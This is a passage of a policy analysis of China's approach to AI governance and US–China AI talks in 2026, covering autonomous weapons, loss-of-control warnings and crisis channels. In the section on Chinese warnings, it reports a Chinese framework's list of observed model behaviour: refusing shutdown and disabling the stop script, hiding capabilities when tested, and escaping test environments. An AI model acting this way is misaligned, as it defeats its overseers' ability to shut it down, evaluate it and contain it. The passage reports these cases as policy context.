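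Beijing's main public commitments, as set out in the texts named here, do not include these limits. Chinese officials may have discussed any of them in private or in lesser-known documents.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

China has taken part in all three international summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, but its support has declined. It endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint at the second, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but China and the United States did not.

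Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation to Spain. According to Geopolitechs, he said that countries should give up their obsession with absolute military advantage and keep weapon systems under human control. He added that China would not engage in an AI arms race but would bring AI into its armed forces according to "objective national security needs". Beijing decides what those needs are, so it could expand its military use of AI and still say it had kept the promise.

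The ministry's account of the summit does not explain why China declined to sign. Jin gives three reasons: the declaration's principles were vague, it might have entrenched the advantage of Western countries that started earlier, and China needed room to develop its own military AI because it was catching up fast. The last reason is the most candid, and it resembles the motive he attributes to Washington, which is to avoid rules in order to protect its lead. It also conflicts somewhat with the complaint about vagueness, because a more precise declaration would have left both countries' armed forces less room.

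China's position on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, is older and more detailed. China prefers to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. In 2021 Chinese ambassador Li Song told a CCW conference in Geneva that great powers especially should show restraint in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. In October 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported a legally binding agreement "when conditions are ripe". A year later the ministry largely repeated this position and added that countries should first agree on what they were regulating.

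Such a treaty would ban very little if China's definition prevailed. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako, sets out the test from a Chinese working paper of 2022. China would prohibit a weapon only if it had all five of these traits:

1. It is lethal.
2. It is fully autonomous, and nobody can intervene while it operates.
3. Nobody can shut it down.
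4. Its effects are indiscriminate.
5. It evolves in ways that people do not control.

The ban covers only weapons that have all five traits. A drone that chose its own targets and killed people without human approval would fall outside it if an operator could call the drone back, because the drone would lack the third trait. A drone that nobody could call back would also fall outside the ban if it reliably attacked only tanks, because it would lack the fourth. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five traits, since it would endanger their own troops.

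China would regulate the remaining weapons by requiring "appropriate" human involvement. Mako thinks this allows a person to supervise a system and step in when necessary, without approving each attack. He also warns that commanders are harder to hold responsible for an unlawful killing when a machine made most of the decision. Under the laws of war, China must review new weapons before using them, but it reveals little about how it does so. Mako acknowledges that other major powers are similarly secretive.

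The definition also affects how much the Shenzhen understanding on military AI could achieve. A general who ordered a swarm of drones into battle and watched the swarm on a screen could satisfy both the rule Bessent described and China's standard, even if the drones picked every target themselves.

In UN votes, Beijing has opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons less than Washington has. On November 6, 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution urging governments to complete the elements of an agreement on these weapons. Mako reports that 156 states voted in favor. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. In September 2026, the CCW's expert group agreed on elements without settling whether they should be binding, according to a United Nations transcript. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries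 accepted the text. China did not block the text, though it could have because the group works by consensus.

The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave China another chance to show how much it wanted a treaty. Beforehand, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that only about a dozen states opposed binding rules, and it named the United States, Israel and Russia, but not China, among them (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The delegates agreed to develop regulations by 2028 (Arab News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). They left open whether the rules would be legally binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

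China therefore gave up little by offering conditional support. As long as Washington and Moscow resist a binding treaty, Beijing can favor one in principle without saying when conditions will be "mature". The next two years of negotiation will test that position, because delegates will have to define the weapons they intend to restrict. China could show that it wants a meaningful rule by dropping the requirement that a weapon have all five traits.

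### The state of each issue in December 2026

The table lists limits and channels that American officials or outside proponents of guardrails have sought, and policies that Washington wants Beijing to tolerate. "Agreed" means both governments have accepted the item, even if they have not worked out the details. "Not answered" includes subjects the cited texts omit and questions officials avoided. "Refused" requires an explicit objection or a decision not to sign.

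| Class | Issue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | AI dialogue on risks and benefits | White House and Chinese foreign ministry lists, September 2026 |
| Agreed | Incident channel, with no published procedures | The same two lists |
| Agreed | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' Lima readouts, November 2024 |
| Agreed | More UN talks on autonomous weapons, with rules due by 2028 | Arab News, November 2026 |
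| Offered with conditions | A binding treaty on autonomous weapons, when conditions are "mature" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, October 2025; five-part definition in Lieber Institute |
| Offered with conditions | No AI arms race, subject to China's security needs | Li Chijiang, in Geopolitechs, February 2026 |
| Offered with conditions | Nuclear arms control talks, if Washington respects China's core interests | Lin Jian, in DW and Liang, July 2024 |
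| Not answered | Slowing AI development | Guo Jiakun, in Xinhua, September 15, 2026 |
| Not answered | A cap on computing power | Absent from the Action Plan, July 2025, which favors faster building |
| Not answered | Inspection or verification of AI limits | Absent from the Action Plan and the September 2026 lists |
| Not answered | Limits on releasing open-weight models | Absent from the Action Plan, which promotes open-source AI |
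| Not answered | Exchanging methods for testing advanced models | Bessent's proposal in The Straits Times, November 2026; absent from Xinhua's Shenzhen readout |
| Not answered | Human involvement in all major military actions | Bessent's account in AsiaOne, November 2026; absent from Xinhua's Shenzhen readout |
| Refused | The 2026 REAIM declaration on military AI | Geopolitechs, February 2026 |
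| Refused | Treating American chip controls as legitimate | Guo Jiakun, in Xinhua, and the commerce ministry, in Global Times, November 17, 2026 |
| Refused | Competition as the definition of the relationship | Wang Yi's summit briefing, May 2026 |

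## Rival explanations of Beijing's conduct

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Trump told reporters on November 20, 2026, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails" for AI. Beijing has not published anything as definite. Analysts offer four explanations for its mixture of agreement and silence: Beijing fears AI, wants equal status and a role in writing the rules, wants time to catch up, or wants calm relations for the sake of its economy.

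Nobody outside the leadership can observe these motives, and several could apply at once. But they lead to different predictions, so the evidence can at least favor some over others.

### Four motives and their predictions

The case that Beijing is motivated by fear of AI rests on China's own documents. Chinese regulators warned in official guidance in September 2024 that AI could escape human control, and they have expanded the warning every year since. In February 2025 a group of Chinese specialists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. A study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) concludes that the association elevates experts "who appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risk". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University expressed a similar concern in May, warning that one country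 could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack. If fear is the main motive, Beijing holds back because it distrusts Washington, and it would accept real limits if it trusted both sides to keep them.

Those who emphasize status think Beijing cares most about who writes the rules. The scholar Chen Zhimin gives a favorable version of this view in a *People's Daily* article, *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026). He argues that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and help set the agenda, and he credits China with leading the effort to give developing countries more say. Kenton Thibaut and Iria Puyosa of the Atlantic Council describe much the same diplomacy as a contest for influence. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, uses the same explanation for China's view of an AI slowdown. He calls AI a "core sovereignty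 capability" for Beijing and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

One explanation is that Beijing is trying to gain time. Yu writes that China is focused on "buying time to build technological self-reliance", and Wu Xinbo told Chinese readers something similar in May. Bessent takes a related view, that Beijing talks only because it is behind. A more specific version of the explanation holds that Beijing also uses the talks to loosen chip controls. The best evidence is the Chinese delegation's attempt in Geneva in 2024 to reverse the limits on technology sales.

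Yu also offers an economic explanation. She thinks China wants to carry out the core of its 15th Five-Year Plan, the national program for 2026 to 2030, while avoiding an uncontrolled confrontation. Zongyuan Zoe Liu's description of the relationship as "managed rivalry through bilateral bargaining" fits this explanation. If it is right, AI is on the agenda largely because Washington put it there, and Beijing agrees to discuss it because refusing would worsen the atmosphere for trade.

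| Motive | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI | Binding safety rules at home, even when they cost Chinese companies something | Developers remain free to ignore safety guidance |
| Status and influence | Support for rules China helped write, and refusal of similar ones from Washington | China accepts an American proposal largely as it stands |
| Time and chips | Long talks, few commitments, and less interest as Chinese technology improves | China offers costly limits while it is still behind |
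| Economic stability | AI talks that follow the trade calendar and stop if the trade truce fails | AI talks outlast a break in trade relations |

### Chinese warnings about loss of control

A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), traces the official warnings. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024, said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The second version, released a year later, added that such behavior could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. It also warned that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its countermeasures included leaving sensitive material on those subjects out of the training data.

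China released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that China released it at the opening of an annual cybersecurity week. A national standards committee known as TC260 drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

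TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control as only a scenario, and lists behavior that the industry has already reported. Some models refused to shut down and disabled the script meant to stop them. Others recognized that they were being tested and hid their capabilities, or broke out of the test environment into real external systems. The preface describes AI as beginning to accelerate its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which models help to build better models. It calls for "attention and vigilance" about whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can predict and control.

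These are specific concerns, and safety researchers in the United States share them. But the same document names the promotion of AI innovation as the "first priority". On catastrophic risks, its opening principles contain only a pledge to "actively study" guidelines on which countries could agree. It also lists export controls by "certain countries" as a security risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. This complaint against Washington appears alongside faulty code and poisoned data. The committee published the framework in Chinese and English together, so it evidently had foreign readers in mind as well as Chinese engineers.

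The framework does not bind developers. In a television interview, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it guidance rather than compulsory law, but added that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies. Geopolitechs similarly described the first version as a "toolbox". Chinese companies need good relations with regulators, so such guidance can have some force. But it has not stopped them from pursuing the technology that worries the drafters. The LessWrong post reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

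Regulators have been more demanding about AI agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other departments issued joint guidelines that, according to Reuters, require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's decisions. But Chinese standards allow, and do not require, developers to commission outside safety assessments.

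A national law could make such guidance mandatory. On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers and operators would have to strengthen risk management and disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. These disclosures would also help the incident channel work.

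Wang also promised companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can try out products under looser rules. Sina (2026) reported that the commission had already promised on July 31 to speed up the law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the day after Wang spoke that China still had no single national AI law. China does regulate particular uses of AI, such as synthetic media and generative AI services. Wang's statement was a plan and placed no immediate new obligations on developers.

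### The *Qiushi* essay

The gravest warning came from the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Qing Yuan writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, AI could develop goals that humans don't expect and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on November 27 in a shorter article that directed readers to the full essay.

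Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. A LessWrong post that quotes him cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The byline looks like a pen name, which would add to the essay's authority.

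Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. The essay proposes better tools to detect risks, emergency systems and safety red lines, but it does not call for slower development or say where the red lines should be. Because rival blocs cannot agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these would not do much about a model that had escaped its developers' control. Qing Yuan blames geopolitics for the lack of progress on harder subjects, including military AI and joint risk assessments, and accuses "certain countries" of imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs.

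A government that feared AI could publish such an essay, since building trust on easy subjects is a common way to approach hard ones. A government that mainly wanted to lead developing countries could publish it too, since climate warnings and public health are what Beijing offers them. The warning about human survival is evidence that Beijing fears AI, but the program that follows is equally good evidence that it wants status.

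Senior officials also differ about what to fear. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay of his own on September 13. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that it does not mention human extinction. Chen worried most that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability, and then about cyberattacks that expose sensitive data. According to Reuters, he also described advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. A minister with these priorities might well welcome a warning line for cyberattacks, but he would have less reason to accept limits on Chinese models, which he may see as part of the defense.

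The warnings have grown sharper since 2024, so they are hard to dismiss as a performance for one summit. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the American commentator Smith (2026) wants to make China "properly scared", but some of the people who write China's official guidance apparently already are. Their concern has not yet produced the binding and costly rules that the fear explanation predicts. It could still be sincere, because Americans behave in much the same way. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but prize AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

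### Status, time and trade

Beijing's treatment of international texts only partly fits the status explanation. Founding WAICO, promoting the UN as the main channel and refusing to sign the last two declarations on military AI all fit well. But in 2023 China endorsed the declaration at the British-hosted Bletchley summit and the first call to action on military AI, in The Hague. In September 2026 it accepted an incident channel that Trump's Treasury secretary had proposed only days earlier. Beijing can evidently accept another government's idea when it requires little of China and Chinese officials help write the text.

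The status explanation also combines two aims that can conflict. A private channel with Washington gives China equal standing with the United States, and Yu reports that some Chinese observers think Washington has finally begun to see Beijing as a strategic peer. But the channel excludes the developing countries whose voice Chen Zhimin wants to strengthen. Because a desire for status could explain either accepting or refusing the channel, Beijing's acceptance is weak evidence for this explanation.

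Chinese scholars' views on guardrails give the explanation more support. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao, both of Tsinghua, favor narrow technical arrangements and care little about who thought of them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan accepts shared guardrails if Americans do not write them alone. Wang Peng and Long Yushuai are more suspicious, and they objected in July when the White House added its own words to the May formula. Cai, Wang and Long distrust American control of the terms, and joint drafting could reduce that distrust. Jin Liang, a journalist at the *Beijing Daily*, doubts that either country could verify the other's promises about military AI, a problem that better drafting would not solve.

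If Beijing talks only because it is behind, its interest should fall as the gap closes. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October. Over those months Beijing became more willing to talk, moving from an undated promise of dialogue to a first session and an incident channel. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because by other measures Chinese models are still eight or nine months behind, and Chinese chipmakers are much further behind.

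The talks by themselves also give Beijing little time to catch up. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel would restrain American AI development or change the balance of AI power. American companies can keep building, and Washington can keep tightening its chip rules, as it did in November. The wider truce does help Beijing catch up, because it makes sudden new restrictions less likely. Beijing is also unlikely to be talking mainly to obtain chips, since it stopped the H200 at its own customs, though it may still want chipmaking equipment or access to computing power abroad.

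Beijing's interest in economic stability explains more of the bilateral record. The AI talks began inside the trade negotiations, and AI came near the end of Beijing's September list. The talks also continued after the new chip rule, while both governments hoped to extend the tariff truce. The 2024 nuclear arms talks had no such link to trade, and Beijing suspended them over Taiwan.

The trade setting is limited evidence of Beijing's motives, however, because Washington did at least as much as Beijing to create it. Lonergan writes that American officials proposed the dialogue at Bessent's meeting with He Lifeng, who would naturally answer a treasury secretary raising the subject. A wish for calm trade relations also cannot explain three editions of a domestic safety framework. Economic stability is the best available explanation of why Beijing talks to Washington about AI, while fear better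 explains what Chinese regulators and theorists write about it. So far the two motives have not required different decisions.

### Whether Beijing would use the channel in a crisis

China's record with military hotlines gives reason for doubt. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who could discuss it. The two defense ministries opened a direct line in 2008. On February 4, 2023, just after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a secure call between the defense ministers. China's defense ministry later said Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing has treated a good atmosphere as a condition for talking, even though American officials most want a hotline for times when relations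 are bad.

Beijing has sometimes taken American calls. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, who took both calls, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Chinese commanders were anxious at the time and wanted the information. After the balloon incident, Beijing was angry and had more to explain than to learn. If this pattern holds for AI, Chinese officials would probably accept an American warning that a rogue agent was attacking Chinese networks, but would be less likely to call Washington about a Chinese model that was attacking American networks. There are too few cases to settle the matter, and all of them involved armed forces.

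Placing AI in the trade talks also puts the AI dialogue at risk if the tariff truce collapses. The officials who know each other best on AI would then be on opposite sides of a trade war, and Beijing has suspended official contacts before to show displeasure.

Open communication channels also do not guarantee that one side will believe the other. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation that Swaine helped organize in the 2010s, with American and Chinese teams and funding from the US military as part of a long-term project. The teams played out a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, and the Americans moved an aircraft carrier away from the disputed area to reassure Beijing. This alarmed the Chinese team, who thought the carrier could launch combat operations from its new position while being harder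 to attack.

The simulation did not involve AI, and one exercise is weak evidence about how governments behave. Its lesson applies to both sides, since the American team failed to foresee how its move would look. An American AI company might make a similar mistake if it found a dangerous flaw in its model and cut off a Chinese hospital's access overnight. Officials in Beijing could take this for the start of a technological attack. A message over the incident channel would give them the American explanation, but they would judge it by what they already believed about American intentions.

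Swaine wants Washington to change those beliefs by adopting "constructive strategic stability" and giving it substance through political assurances tied to restraints that each side can verify. Neither government has yet set out such assurances. Other American specialists propose smaller first steps. In China Daily's report of an October discussion at Brookings, Kyle Chan proposes "selective sharing", starting with limited and even public information about incidents. Sheehan hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition, and suggests that experts compare how they test models that behave differently when they detect a test.

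James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, is more skeptical. He said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would settle for standards and guidelines. Lonergan also distinguishes the arrangements from arms control, since they have no verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may prevent accidental escalation. Beijing's motive matters less for such steps, because even a government that only wants a year of calm trade for its exporters has reason to avoid a war over a malfunction.

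### Observations that would separate the explanations

Beijing's motive matters more if Washington wants China to give something up. The text of the promised AI law would then be the best evidence of whether Beijing fears AI. If the law required independent tests before a powerful model's release and let regulators block a model that failed, it would impose real costs on Chinese companies whether or not Americans were watching. If it dealt mainly with content and industrial promotion, that would suggest the warnings in *Qiushi* had not changed policy.

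If the tariff truce collapsed, Beijing's response would show whether it engages on AI because it fears the technology or because it wants economic stability. If it kept the incident channel open while both countries raised tariffs, it would be treating AI as a danger in its own right. If it closed the channel along with the trade talks, AI was probably one of many items in a broader negotiation. The people Beijing sends to the next dialogue session may offer an earlier clue. A delegation made up only of trade officials would fit the economic explanation, while specialists who test models for loss of control would suggest that China has something technical to learn or to offer.

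Washington could test whether concern for status explains Beijing's conduct by inviting Chinese officials to jointly redraft a proposal that Beijing has ignored, such as an exchange of testing methods. If Beijing then accepted substantially the same terms, that would suggest that American authorship had been the obstacle.

The desire for time is the hardest motive to isolate, because a government playing for time and one seeking calm would both avoid a quarrel now. Once Chinese companies could train leading models on Chinese chips, a government that had wanted only time would lose interest in the talks, while one that valued stability would keep attending. By Bessent's estimate, Chinese companies are many years from that point. An American offer to trade lasting access to chipmaking equipment for a verified limit on AI would reveal Beijing's motive much sooner, but neither government has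 publicly proposed such a trade.
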